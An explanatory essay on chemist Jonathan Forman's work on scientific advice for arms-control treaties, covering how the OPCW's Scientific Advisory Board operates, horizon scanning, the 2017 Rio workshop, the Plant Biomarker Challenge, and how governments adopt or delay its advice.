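# Jonathan Forman on scientific advice for treaties facing fast-moving technology

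## Jonathan Forman and the scientific advisers of the Chemical Weapons Convention

Jonathan Forman is a chemist who works on scientific advice for arms control and disarmament treaties. From March 2013 to January 2020 he was the first Science Policy Adviser at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and provides for inspection. Forman often writes about the difficulty that the CWC's prohibitions stay fixed while chemistry changes, and that many of the diplomats who run the treaty have no scientific training. He argues that the treaty can stay relevant only if its members keep learning, and that this takes a standing body of independent advisers, regular contact with working scientists and industry, and diplomats who know enough science to use the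 advice.

Forman came to this work from biotechnology. He earned a doctorate in physical organic chemistry at the California Institute of Technology, then worked for a series of start-ups and later as an independent consultant on tests that analyse genes, detect molecules with antibodies or capture cells, according to the International Science Council's *Dr. Jonathan Forman*. At the OPCW he was also Secretary to the Scientific Advisory Board (the Board), the 25 independent scientists who advise the organisation's Director-General, according to the World Science Forum's *Dr Jonathan Forman* (2019). He later joined Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, where World Affairs' *Jonathan Forman* places him in a group on global security technology and policy.

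More recently he has written about biological weapons. In August 2024 the International Science Council, a non-governmental body of some 250 scientific unions, academies and research councils, set up an expert group on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1975 treaty that bans biological weapons and has no implementing organisation like the OPCW. In *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025) set out the group's case for giving the BWC its own advisory body. Much of Forman's other writing is also co-authored, and until 2020 he wrote as an official of the organisation he was describing. His position there is some reason to discount his praise of the Board, but less reason to doubt his account of how it works.

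### A ban that turns on purpose

The CWC forbids its 193 States Parties, the countries bound by it, to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and obliges them to destroy any they have. Clapham and Hotchkiss, both science staff at the OPCW, report in *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (2025) that inspectors verified the destruction of the last declared stockpile in July 2023. Destroying the declared stockpiles, which held more than 72,000 tonnes of agent, had taken 26 years.

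Many toxic chemicals have legitimate uses, and anyone drafting such a ban has to account for them. In *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific*, Forman and Alexander Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, explain how the negotiators did this (Forman and Kelle, 2022). The CWC defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. Toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless their holder intends them for a purpose the treaty permits and keeps them in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Munitions and devices designed to release toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons, as is equipment designed specifically for use with those munitions, even if it contains no chemicals.

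The same molecule can be lawful for one use and a weapon in another. Nitrogen mustard is a blister agent and, as a salt, a cancer drug. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, but investigators have implicated it as a weapon in Syria. The CWC allows police to use tear gas but bans soldiers from using it as a weapon of war. The treaty does not normally cover napalm, explosives and herbicides, because they do not harm people through toxicity, but it would cover them if someone deliberately exploited their toxic properties.

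The ban applies to chemicals according to their purpose, so it can cover substances that nobody foresaw. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* on the CWC describes the definition as deliberately broad enough to cover "all known, unknown and future toxic chemicals".

A test of purpose is hard to apply in inspections, however, because inspectors cannot visit every site that holds something poisonous and ask what it is for. The Schedules, three lists of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection, make the job manageable. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have developed, produced, stockpiled or used as weapons, chiefly nerve and blister agents, along with some key precursors and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. Schedule 2 covers other chemicals toxic enough to serve as weapons, and precursors. Schedule 3 covers further former weapons and precursors. Many of the chemicals in Schedules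 2 and 3 are commercially important. Inspectors also visit some plants that make organic chemicals on none of the lists. A chemical missing from the Schedules is still illegal as a weapon, but the special rules for listed chemicals do not apply to it.

The negotiators drew the Schedules from twentieth-century arsenals. Forman and Kelle note that, as of March 2022, States Parties had updated them once, adding four groups of nerve agents after the 2018 poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. The Schedules also cover more chemicals than they appear to. In *The Impact of Science and Technology on the Implementation*, a set of slides for newly posted diplomats, Forman (2015) pointed out that some entries describe a general chemical structure, and he could not put a limit on the number of variants. At the time, about 35,000 scheduled chemicals had entries in the main registry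 of chemical substances, while the OPCW's own reference database held mass spectra, the measured patterns used to identify a substance, for about 5,000.

### How the Board works

The idea of a scientific board came out of the negotiations on inspection. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* explains that once negotiators had agreed to verify parts of the chemical industry as well as the destruction of stockpiles, they saw that the treaty would not last unless someone kept up with the relevant science. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2023) cites paragraphs 21(h) and 45 of Article VIII as the Board's legal basis.

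Forman (2015), in *Science, Technology and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, quoted paragraph 21(h) to his audience of diplomats. The paragraph requires the Conference of the States Parties, where all members meet, to review scientific developments that could affect the treaty's operation and to direct the Director-General to establish a Scientific Advisory Board. With the Board's help, the Director-General then gives specialised advice to the Conference, to the Executive Council (a smaller governing body) or to individual States Parties. The Board therefore formally advises only the Director-General. Hotchkiss and Clapham describe it as advising the Director-General "and by extension States Parties".

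States Parties nominate candidates and the Director-General appoints 25 of them. Members serve up to two consecutive three-year terms and sit as individuals, not as delegates of their governments, according to *The Intersection of Science and Chemical Disarmament* (2015), which Forman wrote with Beatrice Maneshi, who had worked with him as an intern. The members come from universities, industry and government laboratories. Sitting as individuals frees them from any duty to follow instructions, but a scientist whom a government has nominated, and may also employ, still has some reason to be careful. Clapham and Hotchkiss therefore overstate the effect when they write that individual membership keeps the advice objective and politically neutral.

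The Board has met since 1998, usually once or twice a year, and invites outside experts to its sessions. When a subject needs longer study, a temporary working group of Board members and outside specialists examines it for a fixed period. The group gives its recommendations to the full Board, which presents its own to the Director-General. The Director-General can also ask the Board a question directly. In 2014 and 2015, for example, the Board answered requests for advice on medical treatment after exposure to blister and nerve agents.

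The Board's largest product is its report to each Review Conference, the meeting about every five years at which States Parties examine how the treaty is working. The fifth such report appeared in February 2023, three months before the conference, and Clapham and Hotchkiss count a record 45 recommendations in it. The Director-General, who heads the organisation, responds in writing, so States Parties can read that response alongside the scientists' findings. Before the 2013 conference, the Board's report was dated 29 October 2012 and the response 31 January 2013. CBW Events records that the 2023 report also received a formal response.

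The Board has no power over the treaty. Forman's slides for diplomats show recommendations passing from working group to Board to Director-General, who "determines which recommendations to act on". Some recommendations need action only by the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat. For instance, in the report of its 39th session (OPCW, 2025), the Board urged the Secretariat to recruit more people with expertise in emerging technologies. Anything that involves treaty policy goes to the States Parties. The Board can advise on a proposed change to the Schedules, but it cannot make the change or settle what a disputed phrase in the treaty means.

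The long dispute over sedating chemicals for police use illustrates this division of labour. Russian security forces ended a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002 by spraying such a chemical, and both hostages and hostage-takers died. The Board then reviewed the science intensively. But States Parties settled the political question of whether spraying such chemicals could count as law enforcement, a permitted purpose. In 2021 they voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, that it could not.

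The slides also describe the Board's recommendations as independent of the Technical Secretariat. Forman, who was on the Secretariat's staff, ran the Board's business as its Secretary, and Hotchkiss now holds both of his posts. An arrangement like this is hard to avoid, because the Board's 25 members meet once or twice a year and need somebody to prepare the papers. The Board's independence therefore depends on its members agreeing the text, not on separation from the organisation it advises.

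### The argument for standing advice

The same steps recur across Forman's talks and essays, and together they make an argument:

1. The CWC's prohibitions are permanent.
2. The science that people use to apply them keeps changing.
3. Many of the people who decide how to apply them are not scientists.
4. So the treaty needs a continuing source of independent scientific advice.

Forman and Kelle point out that the treaty's obligations are of unlimited duration. The ban already covers every toxic chemical that anyone will ever make, so a new nerve agent opens no gap in it. The treaty still needs scientific advisers because new science can make the means of enforcing the ban out of date. An inspector needs a reference spectrum to recognise an agent, a laboratory needs a method that works on degraded samples, and a government needs to know which of its factories it has to declare. Microbes and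 enzymes, for example, now make chemicals that factories used to make by conventional reactions, and States Parties disagree on whether factories that use them fall under the treaty's phrase "produced by synthesis".

Forman's 2015 slides illustrate the pace of change with a graph. The registry of chemical substances was growing by about 15,000 entries a day, and a public database of gene sequences by about 27,000. Such counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because few of the new substances are likely to be both toxic and practical enough to make a weapon, and a database can double without changing an inspector's job. Forman seems to have seen the problem, since in one of the two slide decks he asks on the next slide what the graph means and how applicable it is. Changes in how industry makes chemicals and in what laboratories can detect are better evidence for his premise.

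Forman's third premise is that many policymakers differ from scientists in their training and in their attitude to uncertainty. In *The Provision of Scientific Advice for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaty Organisations* (2019), he lists the kinds of decision that a treaty's policymaking bodies take: approving new inspection equipment, adding data to validated databases, paying for research, and reviewing the analytical results of an investigation into a suspected breach. He observes that many of the people who take these decisions "have no formal scientific training". In *Chemistry and Diplomacy* (2015), an essay for chemistry teachers, he remarks that scientists welcome some uncertainty in an answer because it gives them a new question, while in politics uncertainty can end a career. He also expects diplomats who want sound technical advice to ask sound technical questions.

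These premises establish that the people deciding need scientific help and will go on needing it, but not that the help must come from a standing board. The OPCW could rely on its own staff scientists, call a panel whenever a question came up, or leave each government to bring its own experts. Forman prefers a permanent and independent body because of how it compares with these alternatives. Under such a board, a government with few scientists gets the same advice as a government with many, and delegations that distrust one another or the Secretariat have less reason to dismiss findings that experts from many countries have agreed on.

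The BWC has relied on occasional panels and papers from national delegations. Forman and colleagues found that only twelve States Parties and the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, submitted papers on science or science advice between its Eighth and Ninth Review Conferences. They attribute this partly to a lack of resources. This is decent evidence that relying on governments for scientific advice favours those with scientists to spare, but it does not show that the CWC's design is the right replacement. Forman and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that no single model fits every treaty.

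In a conference abstract, Forman (2017) describes science as only one of many things that policymakers have to weigh. On this view, a scientific advisory board has not failed if governments decline its good advice.

### New science as an opportunity

Forman's second claim, made with Maneshi, is that treaty officials' worry about the harmful uses of new science overshadows its possible benefits. Much modern chemistry is dual-use, meaning that people can turn it to peaceful or harmful ends, and security officials tend to notice the harmful ones first. Maneshi, Forman and others cite historical examples of both. Research on pesticides led to the first nerve agents, but doctors who examined the victims of mustard agent found the first chemotherapy drugs, which Forman calls "perhaps an example of a reverse dual-use discovery".

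Forman's 2015 slides on the convergence of chemistry and biology list biosensors, microbes that break down chemicals, and better protective materials, decontaminants and medical treatments as benefits. Forman and Kelle note that the drugs now available against nerve agents date from the 1950s and 1960s, and that scientists still do not fully understand how sulfur mustard raises blisters. A policy that treated all research on toxic chemicals as a threat would leave both problems unsolved. Maneshi and Forman also think that joint research builds trust between States Parties, although they admit that governments disagree about how much technology the treaty obliges them to share.

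Forman and Kelle also consider actual attacks. The recent cases they list involved chlorine, crude sulfur mustard, a sulfur mine that someone set on fire, and nerve agents used in assassinations, one of them wiped onto the victim's face, and none of this was cutting-edge chemistry. They also discuss Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed nineteen people by releasing sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had considerable money and its own production plants, and it turned to chemicals only after failing with biological weapons. In Tokyo its members released the sarin by puncturing plastic bags of it on trains. Forman and Kelle infer that turning a published discovery into a working weapon still takes expertise, resources and hands-on knowledge.

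Past attackers used old chemicals because these were available and worked. That is a good reason for officials not to watch only for exotic new agents, since they would miss an attack with chlorine. But it is weak evidence of what a future attacker would do if newer methods became just as easy. Forman and Kelle concede that the risk from emerging technologies is uncertain. By 2023 the Board was more worried about it than their essay suggests. Clapham and Hotchkiss report its finding that cheaper and more powerful tools were becoming easier for malicious actors to obtain, and that the technical barriers to using them were falling.

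## How a treaty body can keep track of new science

In 2023 the Board warned that technical barriers were falling. That warning is useful only if States Parties hear it before an attacker benefits from them falling. In their paper on the BWC, Forman and colleagues divide the work of spotting such changes into monitoring, horizon scanning and foresight.

Monitoring means regularly tracking developments already under way, through scientific papers, patents and reports from industry, governments and think tanks. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board's Recommendations to the Fourth Review Conference* contains a typical request that the Board and the Secretariat keep monitoring biotechnology, the use of enzymes for decontamination, and metabolic engineering, which alters a cell's chemistry so that the cell makes a desired substance.

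Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later, often more than ten years ahead. At a Board workshop in 2017, for example, scientists discussed smartphones that could detect chemical agents. These existed only as research projects, and the participants thought reliable use in the field was probably more than five to ten years away.

Foresight is the structured study of possible futures to inform present decisions. A group might write several scenarios in which a state hides a weapons programme, then ask which proposed inspection measures would expose it. Forman and colleagues suggest using scenarios in roughly this way to find weak points in ideas about compliance. They warn that foresight takes a lot of time and money, and that to be useful it needs people from outside science, such as staff from intelligence agencies, industrial risk managers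 and insurers. A part-time board could hardly do this alone, so they propose that it invite people who already do such work to speak or join a working group.

### Why reading is not enough

In 2018 Forman and his co-authors put the world's output at about 2.5 million scientific papers a year, and counted more than 3 million patent applications in 2016. Nobody can read all this, and they argued that reading would not be enough to monitor new science anyway, because the people who build and use a technology know things about it that the literature does not contain.

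The numbers are the weaker half of the argument because most of the papers are irrelevant to the treaty, and the counts of new substances in Forman's slides have the same weakness. The point about practical knowledge is stronger, and talks at the 2017 workshop support it. Marcel van der Schans of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, described a drone that his team was building to find and sample toxic clouds. Exhaust from petrol engines interfered with the sensors, so the team preferred batteries, even though these shortened the flight. Air pushed down by the rotors also disturbed the samples. Jorge Andrés Díaz of the University of Costa Rica, who flies chemical sensors into volcanic plumes, said his team still lost aircraft occasionally and considered the data worth more than the aircraft. Both remarks would be useful to someone deciding whether inspectors should have drones, but a patent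 search would be unlikely to turn up either.

A review limited to chemistry would also miss relevant developments. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board's Workshop on Emerging Technologies* (2017) notes that advances in chemistry and biology increasingly depend on tools from other fields, especially computing and communications. A board of mostly chemists may not know which agricultural engineers to read or which of their results to believe.

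### Bringing outsiders in

The OPCW's oldest channel to working chemists is the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), a worldwide body whose work includes standardising chemical names. IUPAC proposed the arrangement, offering to review key areas of science before a Review Conference and pass the results to the Secretariat. It has organised workshops with the OPCW before later conferences, and the two signed a memorandum of understanding in 2016. Forman and his co-authors admitted that partnerships with scientific societies last only as long as motivated people on both sides keep them going.

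Laboratories provide a more permanent link to new science. The OPCW sends samples from its investigations to designated laboratories, which must pass its proficiency tests. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Third Session* (2022), in November 2021 there were 24 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 21 countries, and 20 for biomedical samples, in 14 countries. Their chemists learn from the tests which methods work on difficult samples, and some also sit on the Board. But most of the treaty's member states had no designated laboratory. Brazil had only just become the first Latin American or Caribbean country with one for environmental samples.

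The Board has no comparable network for industry, only its own members and guests. At its November 2021 session, it heard from an outside specialist on managing risk in the chemical industry and was planning one workshop with industry and another with IUPAC. These contacts probably give the Board a fair idea of how production is changing in general, but they are less likely to reveal what a particular firm is about to do, since companies have commercial reasons to keep their plans private.

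Occasional meetings also leave the Secretariat short of specialists in new technologies. In the report of its 38th session (OPCW 2024), the Board suggested short secondments as an alternative to recruiting these specialists, and named AI and synthetic biology as fields where the Secretariat might need them.

### The Rio workshop

From 3 to 5 July 2017, the Board met 45 scientists and engineers from 22 countries in Rio de Janeiro. The workshop was one of four that informed the Board's report to the 2018 Review Conference. IUPAC, the US National Academies and two Brazilian scientific bodies helped organise it, and Forman was on the organising team. Many of the speakers studied crop disease, ocean microbes, wearable sensors or satellite images and had never worked on disarmament.

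OPCW inspector Katarina Grolmusova spoke near the beginning about missions such as those in Syria. Transport rules can delay equipment or keep it out of a country. Inspectors may have only a short time at a site, and the samples they get are often impure. They must document every sample from collection to analysis and authenticate videos and witness statements, which takes skills outside chemistry. The scientists valued this talk highly because they learned what conditions a device would have to withstand.

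One of the discussion groups then took up the question of which capabilities inspectors need. It listed five:

- safe access to a site;
- the means to detect, identify and monitor chemicals, including by taking and analysing samples;
- accurate records, so that evidence stands up later;
- communications;
- protection from hazards.

The group then matched technologies to these needs, focusing on investigations in dangerous places rather than routine inspections. It suggested robots with remote sensors, tools that show where to take samples, devices that monitor inspectors' health, and better analysis of satellite images.

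It is sensible to ask what inspectors need before asking what is new, because this helps avoid buying equipment they don't need. At the Rio workshop, though, the organisers had chosen the speakers before the group drew up its list, and the technologies it picked were much the same as those on the programme. The organisers had taken their themes from an earlier Board study of verification, so the choice was not arbitrary, but a workshop with different speakers might have identified different needs.

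The participants thought drones were better suited to confirming an attack than to giving early warning, because their flight times are short. Van der Schans estimated that a small drone usually carries 1 to 2 kilograms, while Díaz thought that one carrying a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, would have to lift about 12 kilograms. The participants also pointed out that environmental monitoring could reveal more about a factory than the rules for routine inspections allow, and that only field tests would show how often a detector raised false alarms or missed an agent.

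In *Innovative technologies for chemical security*, Forman, Timperley and colleagues concluded from the workshop that technologies already available or under development could help with investigations, reduce risks to inspectors and improve sampling and analysis. The talks support this modest claim, which leaves open whether inspectors would end up using any of these tools.

### A contest about plants

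In Rio, Forman led the discussion group on opportunities for new technologies. The group suggested, among other things, that the OPCW run open contests, as the International Atomic Energy Agency had done for robots. Participants in another session had asked whether plants could reveal a chemical release. The OPCW later combined the two ideas in its Plant Biomarker Challenge, a €200,000 competition announced on its *Chemistry for Peace* page.

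Plants grow almost everywhere that people live, and they stay in place after an attack. The OPCW asked for proposals to identify plants exposed to a toxic chemical by changes that someone could see or measure on site without destroying the plant. A laboratory would then confirm the exposure by finding a biomarker, a molecular trace left by the chemical. Entrants needed to submit only a written proposal. The rules discouraged work on traditional warfare agents because designated laboratories already had good methods for detecting them in environmental samples and few other laboratories could handle them safely. The rules encouraged work on toxic industrial chemicals, which are easier to obtain.

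The OPCW had received fifteen proposals by the deadline in February 2021, with at least one from each of its five regional groups. The evaluation team recommended funding six, one more than the rules provided for. Each would receive up to €40,000 from the European Union for a year's work. The OPCW also planned to invite all fifteen teams to write a review article together, so that the unfunded ideas would still reach other scientists.

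One study has since shown that the basic idea can work in a laboratory. The University of Amsterdam's *Finding evidence in plants for the use of chemical weapons* (2023) describes research that Mirjam de Bruin-Hoegée carried out with TNO and scientists from several OPCW member states as part of the challenge. The team exposed basil, bay laurel and stinging nettle to chemical warfare agents and looked for proteins that the agents had altered by binding to them. They could still find these traces three months later, in both living plants and dried leaves. This could help an investigator who reaches a site weeks after an attack.

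The study dealt only with the laboratory half of the problem, and with the kind of agent that the rules had given lower priority. A visible warning sign of an industrial chemical such as chlorine would be harder to establish, because many things can discolour a leaf. The OPCW (2024) has called the challenge a success and reused the format for a contest on AI. The original challenge drew a modest fifteen entries from 193 member states, but it produced new experiments for a small sum, which workshops seldom do.

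### What the 2013–2018 review measured

The Rio workshop was one of 27 meetings and workshops that the Board and its temporary working groups held between the Review Conferences of 2013 and 2018. According to slides from the OPCW (2018), 289 people took part, and the Board heard 453 presentations from 201 speakers. The participants came from 58 States Parties, and the process produced 32 reports.

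These figures are good evidence that the Board heard from people outside its own membership, although more than two-thirds of States Parties had nobody taking part. Total attendance was 747, so the average participant came to between two and three events. Repeat attendance helps people build on earlier discussions, but it also means the events brought in fewer new people than the total suggests.

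The figures don't measure how good the Board's foresight was, since a board could hold 27 excellent meetings and still focus on the wrong developments. Judging its foresight would require knowing which important developments it spotted early, which it missed, and which of its concerns came to nothing.

According to the report of the Board's 31st session (OPCW, 2021), a senior Secretariat official described the 2018 review as extremely comprehensive but supported the Board's wish to concentrate on fewer, more relevant areas next time. To do this, a board needs a way to choose those areas.

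### Scoring topics

In a 2025 paper, Forman and colleagues suggest a way to prioritize topics for a proposed Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) body. The body would have a large review group, open to scientists from every State Party, and a committee of up to 25 members that would write the reports. The review group would score each topic's priority from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on some or all of ten criteria, and the committee would concentrate on the topics that scored highest.

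The table gives the criteria, with scores for two example topics, an AI tool at an early stage of development and a portable chemical detector that is ready for use. The topics and scores are this reference's own, not Forman and colleagues'.

| Criterion | Question it asks | Immature AI tool | Portable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the topic fit the treaty's aims? | 5 | 5 |
| Maturity | How ready is the technology, and what have its users shown it can do? | 2 | 5 |
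| Novelty | Is it truly new, or a new way of doing something already possible? | 5 | 2 |
| Urgency | How pressing is it for the treaty? | 3 | 3 |
| Enhancing awareness | Do the people involved in the treaty badly need advice on it? | 4 | 3 |
| Potential for weaponization | Could someone clearly use it to do harm? | 4 | 1 |
| Potential benefits | Could it clearly help to implement the treaty? | 3 | 5 |
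| Global impact | Will it matter worldwide? | 4 | 3 |
| Feasibility of regulation | Are there clear ways to regulate and oversee it? | 1 | 5 |
| Degree of uncertainty | How uncertain are its effects, and could they bring new risks? | 5 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **36** | **34** |

If every criterion counts equally, the AI tool beats the detector by 36 to 34. If the scientists care most about what inspectors could use soon, and so count maturity and benefits twice, the detector wins by 44 to 41, even though their ratings of both technologies are the same. Forman and colleagues give no weights, so a body that adopted their list would still have to choose them, and that choice can strongly affect the ranking.

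The body would also have to settle what some of the scores mean. The example treats high uncertainty as a reason to study a topic. A scientist who thought the body should put firmer knowledge first would reverse the scores in that row, giving the AI tool 1 and the detector 4, and the detector would then rank higher, by 36 to 32. Because the scores are simply added, a topic with almost no relevance to the treaty could still come out near the top if it scored well on everything else. It would be safer to score only relevant topics than to count relevance as one score among ten.

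Scoring is still useful because it makes scientists say why they favour a topic, and a low score for maturity is easier to argue about than a general feeling that something is hype. Forman and colleagues offer the criteria as a starting point and expect the body to refine them. They also see rankings as a way to record disagreement without naming the dissenters, which matters in a treaty body because delegates may judge a minority view by the nationality of the scientist who holds it.

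### Fashion and hindsight

Horizon scanning may follow fashion. Scientists invited to talk about the future tend to talk about what excites their field, and the programme in Rio, with its drones, smartwatches and big data, reflected the interests of its time. The scoring system could make this worse, since it gives points for novelty and uncertainty but none for a long record of use as a weapon.

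Forman and colleagues want an advisory body to weigh the appeal of breakthroughs against practical facts. They point out that neither a biological weapon nor the defence against one needs cutting-edge technology. The history of chemical attacks supports their point, since attackers often used chlorine or mustard agent.

This advice can be hard to follow. According to the OPCW, the Director-General told the Board in 2025 that AI was a priority but asked it to keep a broad view. He also listed synthetic biology, industrial biotechnology, 3D printing, laboratory automation and drones, all of them new technologies. The Board's own agenda has been more mixed. Its 2024 recommendations, for instance, also covered the long-term degradation of old and abandoned chemical weapons.

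A second worry is that hardly anyone checks whether past horizon scans were right. Forman and colleagues, who don't claim that they were, suggest reviewing earlier scans relevant to the BWC to learn about the methods, how people used the results, and how to explain risk to decision-makers.

This is a good idea, but it answers the objection only if somebody does it strictly. A fair review would count false alarms and missed developments as well as successes. Reviewers would also face the problem that a warning can prevent the event it predicts, which makes good advice look mistaken afterwards. Forecasts about equipment are easier to check than forecasts about attacks. For example, the participants in Rio estimated that smartphone detectors were more than five to ten years away. Their estimate was loose, but they named a device and a period, so the Board could now compare it with what inspectors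 carry.

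## How scientific advice reaches decisions

Even an accurate forecast has no effect on a treaty until someone with the power to act on it does so. In 2018 Forman and his co-authors argued that whether this happens depends on the recipients as well as the advisers, because someone has to want the advice and understand it well enough to see what it would change. When inspectors could use the advice, the people who stand to benefit have to champion it. Governments need compelling reasons to change treaty policy, and they have to weigh these against the effects on the rest of the treaty.

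The Board's advice can take effect when the OPCW's staff use it, when the States Parties adopt it in a formal decision, or when a single country applies it at home.

### Use by OPCW staff

Staff can often act without waiting for a vote. A temporary working group of the Board recommended that the OPCW develop the ability to analyse biomedical samples, such as blood and urine from people exposed to a chemical agent. The designated laboratories began practice rounds in 2009, and in 2013 methods they had validated in these rounds helped confirm the use of sarin in Syria. The OPCW did not hold its first official proficiency test for biomedical samples until 2016, so the methods would probably not have been ready if the laboratories had waited for the formal system.

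Forman and his co-authors point out that the finding informed the decisions that led to an international agreement to dismantle Syria's chemical weapons programme. The threat of American air strikes and talks between the United States and Russia also contributed to that agreement, so the laboratory results were at most one cause among several. The case is still good evidence that early advice can prepare an organisation for an emergency. We can learn little from it about diplomats, because the people who took up the advice were chemists who already understood it.

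The Board has also had some way to follow up on its advice. The agenda for its October 2016 session included the status of its earlier recommendations, according to the OPCW's report of the meeting. At that session, the Board asked the Secretariat to work with experienced laboratories on standard procedures for collecting, storing and disposing of biomedical samples.

Advice that costs money to follow can stall even when no vote is needed. In 2025 the Board was still asking for the specialists in new technologies it had wanted a year earlier.

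### Decisions by States Parties

Formal decisions can take much longer. Inspectors can test a sample on site with a portable instrument that separates the chemicals in it and compares each one with a reference database. At first the database held only chemicals on the Schedules. This protected companies' trade secrets, since an inspector could check a factory for undeclared listed chemicals without learning what else it made.

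The restriction suited routine inspections but not investigations of an attack. Sulfur mustard often contains impurities and breaks down into other chemicals in the environment, and any of these can help show that it was once there or how it was made. Forman and his co-authors charted about 100 chemicals related to sulfur mustard, of which only 13 were on the Schedules. An inspector using the original database could therefore have been unable to report evidence of mustard in a sample.

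In 2000, a working group of the Board recommended adding relevant unlisted chemicals. The States Parties approved the change in October 2017, and the OPCW then added several compounds associated with sulfur mustard.

Some of this delay is understandable. Before 2013, OPCW inspectors had never had to analyse samples from an actual chemical attack, so governments were weighing a real worry about trade secrets against a benefit that might never come. The last four years are harder to defend, because by then inspectors were investigating attacks in Syria. The case supports Forman's point that recipients must want the advice, and suggests that even an obvious need may not lead to a quick decision.

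The phrase "produced by synthesis", which determines whether States Parties have to declare certain organic chemical factories, has been in dispute since 1999. The Board holds that it should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance, but some States Parties exclude biological processes. As a result, one government may have to declare a factory that another would leave out.

A report by one of the Board's working groups revived the discussion in 2015, but States Parties still disagreed about its impact and possible exemptions. In 2018 Forman and his co-authors thought the question was unlikely to be settled soon, and it still appears to be open.

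This should not be blamed mainly on scientific ignorance, because a delegate could accept everything the Board says about chemistry and still think these inspections a poor use of money. Declaring a factory brings paperwork and possibly inspectors. Other regulators already oversee large biological plants for safety and environmental reasons, and the Board has suggested that biological processes may offer little advantage for making most scheduled chemicals. The Board has since discussed choosing factories for inspection by the risk they pose, which would at least address the concern about money directly.

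States Parties put off technical questions from the start. Carpenter, a former vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto, reported in 1999 that the Conference had just deferred three issues for another year of study.

*The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice*, an unsigned blog essay from July 2024, finds few formal decisions that adopted the Board's advice outright and names two. One set the concentrations below which mixtures containing certain Schedule 2 chemicals need no declaration. The other created an advisory board on education and outreach, which the States Parties requested in December 2015, according to the OPCW's *Membership of the Advisory Board on Education and Outreach* (2024). In other decisions, such as those on ricin and inspection equipment, the States Parties drew on the Board for information. The 2021 decision against spraying sedating chemicals for law enforcement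 also asked the Board to keep these chemicals under review.

A short list of formal decisions is weak evidence that the Board has failed. The essay also credits the Board's advice with helping to establish the system of designated laboratories, and much technical advice never needs a separate vote. But the list does suggest that proposals are at a disadvantage when they need governments to agree.

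Stefano Costanzi, a chemist at American University, has proposed a way to reduce the need for such agreements. In *Strengthening the CWC Verification Regime* (2024), a statement to the annual Conference, he said that the Schedules should be reviewed often but that current geopolitics made this impractical. He wanted the OPCW and its designated laboratories to pay more attention to dangerous unlisted chemicals instead, and was encouraged that laboratories had identified some quickly in recent years.

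This would let scientists prepare for a new agent while governments argued about whether to list it. But it could not replace a decision on the Schedules, because no one is obliged to declare a chemical just because a laboratory can identify it.

### Voluntary use by one country

Governments can also use the Board's advice without waiting for one another. Each State Party has to declare which riot control agents, such as tear gas, it holds, but the CWC does not list them. It defines them as chemicals not listed in its schedules that rapidly cause sensory irritation or disabling physical effects, which disappear soon after exposure ends. To declare accurately, a government has to work out which chemicals fit this definition.

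The OPCW's Director-General asked its Scientific Advisory Board about riot control agents in 2014 and again in 2017. The Board examined 60 chemicals that had been used as riot control agents, studied for that purpose or recognised as possible candidates. It found that 17 met the treaty's definition and 43 did not. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page dates the advice to 27 March 2017. Officials can now more easily check their stocks for chemicals that do not meet the definition, including some once used for riot control, but no government has to do so.

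In another case, a government did change its practice after the Board advised in 2016 on isotopically labelled chemicals and stereoisomers. An isotopically labelled chemical contains unusual forms of some of its atoms, which scientists use to trace it. Stereoisomers have the same atoms joined in the same order but arranged differently in space. A company handling either variant may not know whether it counts as the chemical named in a Schedule, and the Board explained how to tell. The unsigned essay reports that the United Kingdom updated its guidance on declaring scheduled chemicals as a result. Forman and his co-authors gave the same example in 2018 without naming the country.

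The British change was useful to the researchers, manufacturers and traders who have to follow the rules, but one example is weak evidence about 193 States Parties. Forman and colleagues acknowledge that international advisory bodies often have little visibility or access where national decisions are made. Delegates have to send the advice home, and someone there has to act on it. This probably favours countries whose officials have the time and training to read technical reports, and those countries have the least need for a common advisory board.

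### Helping diplomats understand the advice

Forman's first remedy is the Director-General's written response to the Board, which busy delegates can use to find the recommendations that need their governments' attention. In 2018, for example, the Director-General responded two months after the Board submitted its report for the Review Conference. He encouraged States Parties to look at the recommendations on the Schedules and on industry inspections, since these could affect treaty policy. He also asked them to identify which technologies in the report would meet their own needs.

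The Board also briefs delegates around its meetings, and its chair addresses the annual Conference. In *Statement by Mr Günter Povoden, Chairperson of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board*, Povoden (2024) told the Conference that the CWC was the only disarmament convention with a scientific advisory mechanism in its text.

In 2014 the OPCW began Science for Diplomats, a series of briefings that were more interactive than formal speeches, which leave little room for basic questions. World Affairs credits Forman with launching the series. He gave the first talk on 26 June, during a Board session, on trends in science that mattered to the treaty. According to the OPCW's collection of the early briefings, Hugh Gregg spoke about chemical analysis on 9 July, during a meeting of the Executive Council. The timing made sense because many of the diplomats the organisers wanted to reach were already at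 the meetings.

At a session in March 2017, the Australian ambassador to the Netherlands tasted wasabi while a speaker explained how tear gas irritates people. Both can activate TRPA1, a receptor on nerve cells that triggers a sensation of irritation. The Board finished its advice on riot control agents that month. Feeling the burning start and fade would have helped a diplomat see why the treaty's definition of these agents mentions irritation that soon passes.

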